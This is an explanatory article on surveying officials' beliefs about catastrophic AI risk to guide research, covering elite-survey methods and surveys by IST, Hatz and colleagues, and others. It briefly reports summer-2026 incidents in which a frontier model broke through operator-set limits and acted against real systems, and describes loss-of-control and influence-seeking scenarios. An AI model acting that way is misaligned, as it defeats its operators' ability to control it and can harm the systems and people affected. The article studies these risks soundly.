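# Surveying decision-makers' beliefs about catastrophic AI risk to guide research

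## Why officials' beliefs matter to AI risk research

Surveying decision-makers' beliefs about catastrophic AI risk means asking people in power how dangerous they think artificial intelligence (AI) could become, and using their answers to decide which research on the danger is worth doing. The premise is that much of this research lowers the risk only if someone with authority acts on it. Even a study that specialists admire may achieve nothing if it resolves a doubt that no minister or chief executive has.

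A decision-maker here is anyone whose choices directly affect how people build, use or govern AI, such as a legislator, an official, a military officer or the head of a company. Some have much broader powers than others, and some can act much faster. A legislature can require a safety test of every company in the country, usually after long debate, while a chief executive can hold back a single model immediately.

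Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, but surveyors set different thresholds for what counts. According to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, a 2026 study of expert opinion by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland included mass casualties and major disruption of the world economy among catastrophic outcomes. Another survey might set the threshold at ten million deaths. A respondent could consistently put the risk at 30% under the first definition and 3% under the second, so an estimate of catastrophic risk means little without its threshold.

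Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that kills ten million people is a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors can rebuild. A worldwide dictatorship that could never fall might count as existential even if it caused few deaths. Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control and people cannot regain it, is one possible path to catastrophe. Another is a terrorist using a perfectly obedient AI model to help make a pathogen.

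### What a survey can ask about

"What do officials believe about AI risk?" is really several questions, and different research bears on each.

| What the belief is about | A question that would bring it out | Research that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | What is the chance that AI causes ten million deaths by 2050? | Estimates of how capable and how reliable AI systems are |
| Timing | In what year will AI systems match human experts at most tasks? | Forecasts of AI progress |
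| Cause | If a catastrophe happens, what will most likely have brought it about? | Detailed study of risk scenarios |
| Remedy | Would compulsory testing before release lower the chance, and by how much? | Trials of the tests; histories of regulation in other industries |
| Acceptable risk | What chance of catastrophe is worth running for the benefits of AI? | Estimates of the benefits, and of what delay would cost |
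| Other people's beliefs (second-order belief) | What share of voters would support such a rule? | Opinion polls |

People who agree on one row can disagree on the next. For example, two senators may both have a credence (the probability a person assigns to a claim) of 10% that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050. One expects it to come from a hostile state with better AI, and votes to speed up American development. The other expects American companies to lose control of their own systems, and votes to slow them down. A surveyor who asked only for the probability would miss this disagreement.

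Likelihood and acceptable risk are just as easy to confuse. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. In its foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, who heads IST, recall a decision the physicist Arthur Compton faced in 1942. He had to estimate the probability that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether to go ahead. Physics could inform his estimate but could not determine what chance of ending life on Earth was acceptable.

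IST set out to measure several of these beliefs together. *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) lists subjects including potential harms, timelines, whether governance measures would work, and how much risk policymakers would tolerate given the trade-offs. The stated aims did not include second-order beliefs, meaning what officials think other people believe. These can matter as much as the rest, since an official who privately favours a rule may drop it because she thinks voters would not accept it.

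### Two routes from research to lower risk

A technical fix can reduce AI risk regardless of what government officials believe about catastrophe. Suppose a researcher finds a cheap way to train AI models to follow their instructions more reliably. Developers would adopt it unprompted because customers prefer better-behaved models, and the risk would fall.

Other research has no effect until someone reads it and chooses differently. A test showing that a model can help an amateur make a pathogen gives the company a reason to withhold the model, or a regulator a reason to make the company do so, but the test itself doesn't make the model less dangerous. Forecasts, risk scenarios and draft treaties also depend on someone acting on them. Less obviously, so do technical fixes that add costs. If a method for keeping a system under control doubles the price of running it, developers probably won't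 use it unless a chief executive accepts the cost or the law imposes the same cost on competitors.

Officials have already made a decision of this weight about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive suspending every foreign national's access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. The institute had just finished a survey of experts and of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median respondent in each group gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The directive is not evidence that research influenced the officials' decision.

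Whether a finding changes an official's decision depends on what the official already believes. Suppose three officials would each support compulsory testing of new models if their credence in a catastrophe rose above 10%, which is their action threshold. Their current credences are 2%, 8% and 30%. They all read the same study and accept that its result is twice as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. By Bayes' rule, the odds each of them gives then double, and their credences rise to about 4%, 15% and 46%. Only the second official changes position, because the first is still below the threshold and the third was already above it. (Decision theorists measure such differences with the value of information, which is zero when no possible result would change the choice.) A researcher who does not know an official's starting credence cannot tell which of these cases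 applies.

Even officials who think an AI catastrophe is likely may oppose slowing down if they think delay is riskier. The US Department of War wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers intend. An officer who holds this view could accept much of a paper on misaligned AI and still press on, because the paper addresses only one of the two risks being compared. Research on how much a six-month delay would actually harm the armed forces might do more to change the officer's mind, though most people would not call it AI safety research.

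### Jervis on perception

The argument that leaders act on the situation they perceive, which may not be the one they are in, owes much to political scientist Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use it as the rationale for their survey. By their summary, Jervis held that many conflicts arise from how decision-makers perceive their surroundings, the intentions of others and the effects of their own actions, rather than from a real clash of interests or imbalance of power. For example, a government that sees a neighbour's arms build-up as aggression can justify a hard line, but it would respond quite differently to the same build-up if it thought the neighbour was arming out of fear.

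They extend the argument to AI, saying that a military that misjudges the technology may rely on it too heavily in one field, as a weapon that wins wars, and dismiss it in another where it matters. They add that national security practitioners and policymakers, rather than developers, make the momentous decisions about how AI is used. That claim is too strong, since company heads decide what to train and when to release it, but the argument about perception applies to them too.

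Jervis wrote about the intentions of foreign governments, which nobody can inspect. Engineers can test an AI model, so mistaken beliefs about existing models may be easier to correct. But catastrophic risk mostly concerns systems that do not exist yet, and the evidence about them is roughly as ambiguous as evidence about a foreign government's intentions.

Jervis's earlier article, *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), proposed that decision-makers tend to fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when the data are ambiguous or they are confident in the theory. His evidence included an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, which used trick playing cards whose suits and colours did not match. People took longer to recognise the trick cards than normal ones, and at first sometimes mistook them for normal cards.

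In several of the AI incidents of summer 2026, a frontier model broke through the limits its operators had set and acted against real systems. An official who regards AI as ordinary software can attribute this to faulty security, while one who already fears loss of control will see it as the first instance of that. A careful person could have reached either conclusion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list, among the questions the incidents raised, how to tell real model behaviour from poorly specified test instructions.

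Officials can resist a finding without being unreasonable. Jervis argued that fitting facts to a theory need not be irrational, because anyone who revised a well-supported theory after every awkward observation would never learn anything. He pointed out that Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler, fitted ambiguous evidence to his prior view in much the same way as Neville Chamberlain, who was wrong. Still, he thought decision-makers were more often too closed to new information than too open. His evidence came from laboratory experiments and selected historical cases, and he warned that psychological findings about individuals should be applied to organisations only with great care. His hypotheses therefore only suggest how a ministry might respond to a report on AI.

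Researchers have misperceptions too, often about their audience. In *Deterrence and Perception*, an article from the early 1980s, Jervis observed that statesmen commonly assume their counterparts see the world as they do, and are far more confident of this than the evidence allows. During a dispute with Japan in 1907 and 1908, President Theodore Roosevelt played up the danger in the hope that Britain would restrain the Japanese. The British instead decided that Washington needed the warning, and became less willing to help. A researcher who stresses how powerful AI will become, hoping to make a general more cautious, could similarly persuade the general to buy more of it.

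Jervis also described the British argument of the 1930s over whether a sound economy or a large army would better deter Hitler. Neither side tried as hard as it could have to find out how Hitler saw the matter. Jervis wrote that one would expect every government to have an office for reconstructing how others view the world. A survey of officials serves a similar purpose on a smaller scale, with the advantage that researchers can ask most officials directly.

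### A precedent among researchers

The first surveys about AI catastrophe went mostly to researchers. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran one in August 2020, partly to guide what the field should study next. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had given the original accounts of how AI might end in disaster. Critics had since attacked those accounts, and others had proposed alternatives, often in blog posts that nobody had developed much further. Working out a scenario properly takes a long time, so Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wanted to know first which ones leading researchers found plausible. They also wanted to make the full range of opinion public, because prominent researchers influence what the rest of the field thinks.

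They sent an online questionnaire to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, some independent and the rest at organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy. Seventy-five replied, or 56%. Each respondent had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and then give the probability that each of the following was what had happened:

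- a single AI system with hostile goals quickly became able to dominate the world (the authors called this "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's book);
- many AI systems had learned in training to seek influence, and their eventual failure left humanity extinct or powerless;
- AI systems pursued goals that are easy to measure in place of what people care about, and humanity permanently lost some of its influence over the future;
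- humans fought a war that developments in AI had made worse;
- somebody misused AI on purpose;
- something else.

The authors asked respondents to leave out any scenario to which they had given less than an hour's thought.

The five named scenarios had similar medians, between 10% and 12.5%, and "something else" had the highest, at 20%. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems themselves take or erode human influence, and so about as much to war, misuse and unnamed causes combined. But individuals disagreed sharply. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0, for a random answer, to 6, for the certainty one has about a fair die. Most (69%) said they now thought the "Superintelligence"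 scenario less likely than when they had entered the field.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett concluded that the less familiar scenarios deserved more work, because researchers rated them about as likely as "Superintelligence" but had examined them far less. They also concluded that people should look for scenarios nobody had yet written down. The first conclusion follows fairly well from the numbers. But disagreement that persists after discussion can also be a sign that a question is hard to make progress on. They acknowledged this, but argued that so little work had gone into the question that easy gains probably remained. The survey results could not show whether the disagreement came from a lack of work or from the difficulty of the question.

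Its wording also drew criticism. The authors had defined an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this includes a nuclear war that an advanced AI system would have prevented if someone had built it. The authors replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have made that clear. Another critic objected that too much AI and too little AI require opposite remedies, so a probability that covers both is no guide to what to do. The authors agreed, but they had asked what goes wrong and left interventions to other surveys.

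For anyone hoping to influence a government, the larger limitation is that all 135 respondents were researchers. Their credences are uncertain evidence about the risk. If an official puts the risk at 2%, that is poor evidence that the risk is 2% but fairly good evidence about how the official will vote. The 2020 answers could help someone choose a scenario worth understanding, but they didn't show whether any legislator had heard of it or would act differently after reading the analysis. Six years later, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues could point to many surveys of AI researchers and technology leaders, but they knew of no public data on the same questions from the national security community.

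## Choosing and reaching the people to survey

Researchers are fairly easy to survey about AI. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett could list the ones they wanted, and more than half replied. Officials are harder to list and refuse more often. Political scientists use the term "elite survey" for a survey of people who hold or have held positions of influence. They have written a good deal about the problems with these surveys, mostly on subjects other than AI, and much of it applies to AI too.

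### Drawing up the list

Researchers first have to decide whose beliefs the survey will describe. "American policymakers" might mean only the 535 members of Congress, or it might also include federal officials, generals, state legislators and town councillors. Under the broader definition, councillors will far outnumber the others, so an unweighted average will mostly reflect their views. Either definition is defensible, but a headline that "60% of policymakers" fear AI means something different under each.

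The surveyor next needs a sampling frame, the list from which to draw names. The list for Congress is public and complete. Nobody keeps one of everyone who shapes military AI policy, so the surveyor has to build it from job titles, conference programmes and acquaintances, and will miss people whom nobody on the project knows. Some researchers instead use snowball sampling, asking each respondent to suggest others, as Nathan and Hyams did when they interviewed policymakers about catastrophic risk.

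Once the surveyor has a list, they can invite people from it at random or choose them deliberately. Methodologists often recommend choosing deliberately because they expect random sampling of elites to lower the response rate and bias the result. López (2023), in *The effect of sampling mode on response rate and bias*, tested this using records of 282 samples of political, economic and social elites and data on 2,658 individuals. Both methods produced large enough samples and unbiased estimates of the elites' average age, share of men and ideology, which removes the usual reason to avoid random sampling. Deliberate selection could still bias a survey about AI, because a sample recruited through people who work on AI safety could match the population on age, sex and ideology but contain far too many officials who worry about AI.

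### Who answers

Most people invited to an elite survey may not reply. Walgrave and Joly (2018), in *Surveying individual political elites*, noted that response rates among members of parliament were low and seemed to be falling. They thought this was partly because politicians expect to be taken seriously as individuals and dislike research that combines their answers with those of others. The hard part is getting politicians to take part. Once those in Belgium, Canada and Israel trusted the researchers, they answered even fairly intrusive questions, though the Israelis skipped more of them.

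Elite populations are also small (Vis and Stolwijk, 2020, *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites*), so a low response rate easily leaves too few answers to analyse. If 10% of the 650 members of the British House of Commons reply, the surveyor has 65 people to divide by party and seniority.

Some ways to raise response rates take little money or effort. In *Invitation letters increase response rates in elite surveys*, Giger and Pereira (2025) ran a randomised trial with German and British local politicians, who were more likely to complete a survey if they were invited by post as well as by email. *Elite Experiments* (Duck of Minerva, 2021) reports that elites were more willing to take part when researchers promised anonymity, cited ethics board approval, and explained what participants would gain.

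Anonymity has a drawback when a survey is meant to guide research. If a survey finds that eight of a committee's forty members are just below their action threshold for compulsory testing, a researcher would like to know which eight, but anonymity prevents that. In small groups it also limits what the surveyor can publish, because "a retired admiral on the committee" may describe only one person.

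A low response rate distorts a survey's results most when the people who reply differ from those who don't on what the survey measures. Suppose 1,000 officials are invited to a survey on AI risk, and 200 of them are seriously worried about an AI catastrophe. If 30% of the worried officials reply but only 10% of the others do, the surveyor receives 60 answers from worried officials and 80 from others, and reports that 43% are worried when the true figure is 20%.

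Better invitations may not make the estimate more accurate. If a letter doubled the response rate among both the worried and the unworried, the surveyor would get twice as many answers, but 43% of respondents would still be worried. If it raised the response rate only among the unworried, from 10% to 20%, that figure would fall to 27%. Inviting people to a general survey with a few AI questions would probably work better than announcing the subject, since fewer people would reply because of AI.

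Readers can at least use the response rate to work out how wrong the result could be. In the example, 140 of 1,000 officials replied and 60 said they were worried. The true share could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 860 who didn't reply were worried, to 92%, if all of them were. Both extremes are implausible, but the response rate lets readers judge how much the surveyor is assuming about the nonrespondents.

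Recruiting through personal contacts can make the imbalance worse. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the extinction risk from superintelligent AI, reports that meetings with British lawmakers became easier to get once existing supporters started introducing their colleagues. That is a sensible way to campaign, but a survey that recruited the same way would mostly reach friends of people who already agreed.

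Surveyors can correct some imbalances by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others. If half of all officials serve large towns but 60% of respondents do, each large-town answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and each small-town answer gets 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. If 80% of large-town respondents and 60% of small-town respondents favour a rule, weighting moves the overall figure from 72% to 70%. This works for town size because a census records it. But no register records how worried each official was about AI before the survey, so weighting cannot correct an imbalance in worry unless worry correlates with some recorded characteristic.

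### Local officials in the United States, 2022 and 2023

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys local and state officials for researchers, drew random samples of those serving counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. In the first wave, 524 people completed the questionnaire, and another 504 completed it in the second wave, in May and June 2023. The paper dates the first wave to April and May 2022 in its summary, but to May and June in its introduction and methods. The discrepancy doesn't affect the before-and-after comparison, because the first wave ended at least five months before ChatGPT's release in either case.

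Hatz and colleagues do not report a response rate, which is the paper's main weakness as a guide to what local officials think. Their respondents served places that were larger and more Democratic than the country as a whole. In 2022 the median county in the sample had 42,360 residents, against 25,750 nationally. For townships, the median Democratic share of the 2020 presidential vote was 48% in the sample and 39% nationally. CivicPulse calculated weights, but Hatz and colleagues used them only in their regressions, so the percentages below are unweighted. Because Democrats favour regulation more than Republicans do, true support for regulation was probably a little lower than these percentages in both years.

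| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI: all respondents | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI: Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Government should regulate AI: Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI's effect on the US up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's effect on the US up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

A change in the party mix cannot explain the large rise in support for regulation. Republicans made up 55% of the first sample and 59% of the second, which should have lowered support. The regression, which adjusts for party, age and other characteristics, also shows a clear increase. It does not establish that support rose more among Republicans than Democrats, because the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The authors compared two separate samples instead of following the same people from one year to the next,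 and they acknowledge that something other than ChatGPT may have caused the change.

Whether officials also became gloomier about particular effects of AI depends on how one treats "I don't know" answers. Many respondents gave that answer, including 26% of those asked about AI's effect on international conflicts and 24% of those asked about the probability of a great power war. (According to the methods section, these two questions had no such option, but the reported rates contradict this.) In their main analysis, Hatz and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a neutral answer and found no significant change between the years in any specific expectation. When they instead treated those answers as missing and estimated them from each person's other replies, several changes were significant, with officials in 2023 expecting worse effects on jobs, quality of life, the economy and democracy.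 Someone who does not know whether AI makes war likelier is not predicting that it will have no effect, so the second method seems better, and the paper's statement that expectations held steady is doubtful.

Of the respondents, 52% (54% according to the results section) did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% did. This could help researchers, since people who admit they lack information may be more willing to read it. But 57% of respondents thought their local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years, which gives them little reason to read about it.

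The questionnaire contained no question about human extinction, loss of control, or the probability of any catastrophe. The closest question was whether AI would raise or lower the likelihood of a great power war between 2025 and 2050. 56% of respondents thought AI would raise it, but one might have been thinking of a rise from 1% to 2% and another of a rise from 1% to 30%. The question about AI's effects up to 2100 is even vaguer, because "very negative" could refer to unemployment or to the end of civilisation. Respondents could explain that answer in a text box, and their explanations might show which they meant, but the paper presents only the ratings.

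Of those asked, 72% also thought the country would benefit from regulation ensuring that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Each person saw only five of the fifteen policy proposals, to keep the questionnaire short, so this figure comes from roughly a third of the sample. The proposal also combined safety with fairness, so an official worried only about biased hiring software could have agreed as readily as one worried about a rogue AI system.

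### Many local officials or a few powerful ones

There are enough local officials to sample at random, but a township supervisor has no say over whether a company releases a dangerous model. Hatz and colleagues argue that local officials matter indirectly, citing Seattle, whose AI guidelines influenced Washington state law. That is a fair reason to survey them when studying how states will regulate the use of AI in public services, but a weaker reason to use their beliefs to decide which research on loss of control to fund.

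Very few people could restrict a frontier model within days, and ordinary statistical precision is a poor guide to the value of surveying them. With 504 respondents from a large population, the margin of error for a percentage is about 4 points. If 20 of the 100 US senators replied, it would be about 20 points, too wide to justify publishing the average. Yet those 20 people cast a fifth of Senate votes, and learning that six of them are undecided about compulsory testing could be worth more to a researcher than a precise estimate of opinion in every US county.

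A poll of British members of parliament (MPs) falls between these extremes. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), conducted by the polling company YouGov, found that 44% of MPs felt optimistic about AI and only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the sample was representative and numbered just over 100, which would put the margin of error on the first figure at about 9 points. Because MPs are national legislators, their answers bear more directly on AI law than those of American councillors. But the questions DIGIT describes concern everyday uses of AI. It reports that 67% of MPs were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content, and 46% with AI deciding credit scores and insurance premiums. Neither figure would do much to help a researcher choose between work on bioweapons and work on loss of control.

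### Substitutes for serving officials

If ministers will not answer, a surveyor might ask people who resemble them. The public is the cheapest substitute, and may be a better one than expected. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments run on both ordinary people and political elites (current or former politicians, civil servants, military officers and the like). Each experiment gave some participants different information or a different scenario and measured how their decisions changed. Of 162 such effects, only 19 (12%) differed significantly between elites and the public after a correction for the number of comparisons.

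Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the broad pattern but found a reason not to read much into it. They removed 23 effects that did not belong in the comparison, such as placebos. Of the remaining 139, only 28 were significant among the public and 30 among elites. An experiment that affects neither group will show no difference between them, however differently they think. After pooling similar effects, they found that elites and the public differed in 23% of cases. The figure was 43% among effects that were significant for the public and 63% among those that were significant for elites. These last two figures are probably too high, because selecting large effects in one group makes a gap with the other more likely, and each rests on about 30 cases. Still, given these results, it is risky to test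 a briefing on the public and assume that a minister would react the same way.

Besides reactions, Kertzer compared the attitudes of American foreign policy leaders and the public, using 1,504 matched foreign policy questions that surveyors asked both groups between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers within a given year ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After he adjusted for demographic characteristics, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Leaders therefore disagreed with the public largely because the two groups differ demographically. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) took this to mean that elites argue from their class and demographic biases rather than from expertise.

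A survey on AI could question members of the public who resemble officials. In the sample of local officials from 2022 and 2023, about 72% were men, two thirds had at least a college degree, and more than half of those who gave their age were born before 1961. A pollster could select or weight respondents to match. But a high correlation shows only that both groups rank the questions in a similar order. If officials put every risk at half the level the public does, the correlation would be perfect, but estimates based on the public's answers would be twice the officials' actual credences. Adjusting for age and education also doesn't account for what an official might learn from a classified briefing on what AI systems can do.

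Other researchers differ on how similar elites and the public are. Bram (2025), in *Elitism versus Populism*, found little difference between American politicians and the public in undemocratic attitudes. *How to make elite experiments work in International Relations* argues for studying elites directly, because experiments on other people do not consistently predict elites' decisions. Perrigo (2025), in *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI*, described a poll in which the British public wanted far stricter AI rules than its government did. This is a gap between public opinion and policy, so some ministers may privately have agreed with the public, but using the public's answers to predict what the government would do would still have given the wrong result.

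To learn what officials believe voters think about AI, researchers have to survey the officials themselves. A poll of voters can't show this, because officials may misjudge public opinion. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public, and found that the elites consistently thought the public more isolationist than it was.

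Staff and former officials look like closer substitutes, though there is little direct evidence on them. Kertzer grouped serving and former politicians together, so his overall result cannot show whether the two groups answer alike. Former officials know how decisions get made and can speak more freely. But someone who left government in 2023 has not seen any of the recent AI systems from inside government, and this may matter more than it would for trade policy because AI changes so quickly. Staff are up to date and often write the briefings, so surveying legislative aides could be a good way to learn what information reaches a legislator, but an aide's own credence is not a measure of the legislator's.

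Sometimes an aide fills in a legislator's questionnaire without the surveyor knowing. Guntermann and Lenz looked separately at studies in which researchers met the elites in person, where this is less likely. In those studies, 19% of effects differed between elites and the public, close to the 23% for all studies, so aides answering in secret probably do not explain why elites resemble the public.

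### Who is missing

Before their own survey, Hatz and colleagues knew of only one study of American policymakers' opinions on AI. That study, by Horowitz and Kahn, asked 690 local officials about adopting technologies such as autonomous vehicles and autonomous surgery. Hatz and colleagues list state policymakers, federal agencies and private-sector leaders among the groups that future surveys should reach. The IST survey fills part of that gap. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) summarises its respondents' answers.

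None of these surveys covered officials in the European Union or China. EU officials have to decide how strictly to apply the EU's AI law, which Hatz and colleagues describe as the most comprehensive in the world. Researchers would have the usual difficulty reaching officials in either place. Chinese officials might also reasonably doubt that a foreign researcher could keep a promise of anonymity, and the promise works only if they believe it. Their beliefs matter a great deal to research on international agreements, because the value of a method for verifying a treaty depends on whether both sides would ever want the treaty.

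Surveys of chief executives are common, but nearly all the respondents buy AI or sell products that use it. According to Hatz and colleagues, surveys of business leaders and other elites tend to ask about risks and opportunities for business or research, and respondents worry most about misinformation, inaccuracy and cybersecurity. So few people decide whether to train and release the most powerful models that a survey could not keep their answers anonymous. Each of them would have to weigh how an honest answer might affect investors, regulators and rivals.

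## Asking for probabilities, dates and acceptable risk

The wording of survey questions can affect the result as much as the choice of respondents. Consider a hypothetical deputy minister who puts the chance that AI kills ten million people by 2050 at 4%, and thinks nobody should accept a chance above 1%. She expects AI to match human experts around 2035. Day to day, she worries most about fake videos, because she deals with them every week. She might answer six common types of question as follows.

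| Format | Question | Her answer | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | AI poses a catastrophic threat. | Agree | Whether she means 4% or 60% |
| Ranking | Which three of these eight AI risks are the most serious? | Disinformation first, catastrophe third | Whether she thinks any of them is very serious |
| Probability | What is the chance that AI kills ten million people by 2050? | 4% | How firmly she holds this view, and whether 4% bothers her |
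| Date with a confidence level | By what year are you 10%, 50% and 90% sure that AI will match human experts? | 2029, 2035, 2060 | What she thinks will happen afterwards |
| Acceptable risk | What is the highest chance of such a catastrophe worth accepting for the benefits of AI? | 1% | What she would do about a higher one |
| Open text | What worries you most about AI? | "Fake videos at election time" | Whether she has thought about catastrophe at all |

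Her answers are honest and consistent with each other. But a journalist who saw only her probability and acceptable risk could report that she thinks the danger is four times the acceptable level, and one who saw only her open answer could report that she has more ordinary worries.

### Agreement, rankings and open questions

Agree-or-disagree questions are quick to answer and easy to report. Povaddo (2026), a firm that polls policy elites, surveyed 151 public policy experts in the United States and 150 in the EU in January 2026. It found that 41% of the Americans and 29% of the Europeans believed AI poses an existential threat to humanity. These figures come from the firm's press release, which omits the wording of the question; the full report costs $500. Povaddo drew respondents from its own panel and counted as an expert anyone who shapes, influences or analyses public policy in their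 daily work, so the samples include advocates and analysts as well as lawmakers. Even if both samples had been random, the 12-point gap would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

The word "threat" causes a bigger problem, because someone who gives human extinction a 0.5% chance could reasonably call it a threat. In the IST survey of national security practitioners, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that a majority put the chance of AI-driven extinction within 50 years below 1%. Povaddo's American respondents may not be much more worried than these practitioners, even though they sound it. Povaddo also found that 92% of the Americans and 70% of the Europeans supported stronger regulation of AI. Their support for regulation is probably a better guide to how they would act than their answers about existential threats, although "stronger regulation" could mean many different policies.

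An "Other" option can capture some of the detail that a yes-or-no question misses. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked whether the US should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 61% said yes, 10% said no and 17% were uncertain. Fourteen people chose "Other", mostly to give conditional support. Some of them doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement, and research on verification might change their minds.

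Ranking forces people to choose, which helps when they would otherwise call every threat serious. Asked for the top three threats from AI to US national security, 72% of IST's respondents included adversarial misuse (such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons), 51% automated disinformation, and 39% humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems. But a ranking depends on how the surveyor divides the threats into options. If biological and cyber weapons had been separate options, each might have come below disinformation. All respondents also saw the options in the same order, which IST acknowledges may have favoured those near the top.

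A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the options are. In another question, respondents divided 100 points of funding among six combinations of AI with another technology. Software and cybersecurity came first, but with an average of only 22 points, when an equal split would have given each combination about 17.

Open questions let people raise concerns that the surveyor did not think of. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in 92 countries. In the summer of 2024, the team, based at University College London, emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers, and the response rate was 7.6%. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. The largest were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%), while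 existential risk made up 3.4%.

That figure is low partly because the team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. One answer under "safety" was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is approaching and "we are not ready". Combining all five categories would give at most 12%, or less if some answers fell into more than one. Likewise, combining malicious use with misuse would give up to 20.5%.

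O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives, and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology. The answers don't support conclusions that strong, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance might still name job losses as her main worry if she considers them almost certain. The answers show reasonably well what researchers think of first, but they are a poor measure of how likely researchers think a catastrophe is.

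The same authors criticise surveys that ask for probabilities. Their main example is a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, which asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. They object that this treats respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of seeing the risks. They are right that a question can create the opinion it measures, since a person who has never thought about extinction can still give a number. A surveyor can guard against this by asking the open question before mentioning catastrophe or asking for a probability.

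### The IST survey

IST's questionnaire had over 70 questions and used nearly all of these formats. The Forecasting Research Institute advised on the questions and supplied two of the report's four authors. The Future of Life Institute funded the work. It is a non-profit that hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. IST's stated policy is that its funders do not determine its conclusions.

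The team invited 350 people through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and 111 of them (32%) completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The survey took 30 to 50 minutes and paid $150. Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have felt more pressure to give respectable answers. Of the 111, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. According to Mauro, Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said at the launch event that her institute had found this group very difficult to reach.

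In Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey, 93% of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. The researchers acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important issue. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner say the sample size was designed to keep the audience from being "overly biased in either direction", but a larger sample drawn from the same networks can't remove that bias.

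### Dates

For its questions about timing, IST defined AGI-like systems as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Each respondent gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% sure that such systems would exist. The median year for 50% was 2032, and 80% of respondents gave 2035 or earlier. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report on the survey's web page that the median year for 90% was 2040.

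The later date matters for choosing research. A method of verifying an AI treaty that would take until 2036 to develop could still be ready before AGI, because the median respondent was not 90% sure of AGI until 2040. Someone who knew only the best guess of 2032 might dismiss the method as too late.

Many respondents found the format confusing. Nineteen, at least 17% of those who answered, gave dates in an impossible order, such as a 90% date earlier than their 50% date. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues reordered the dates of two people who had apparently reversed them, and kept only the middle date for the other seventeen. This was sensible, but people who misunderstood the question may have given the wrong middle date too.

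The respondents' median date for the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in all domains, was 2038. Twenty people said the transition would never happen, and the authors do not say whether the median includes them. If all 111 respondents answered and the median excludes those twenty, 2038 is the 46th-earliest of 91 dates. Including them would make the median the 56th-earliest date, which could be considerably later.

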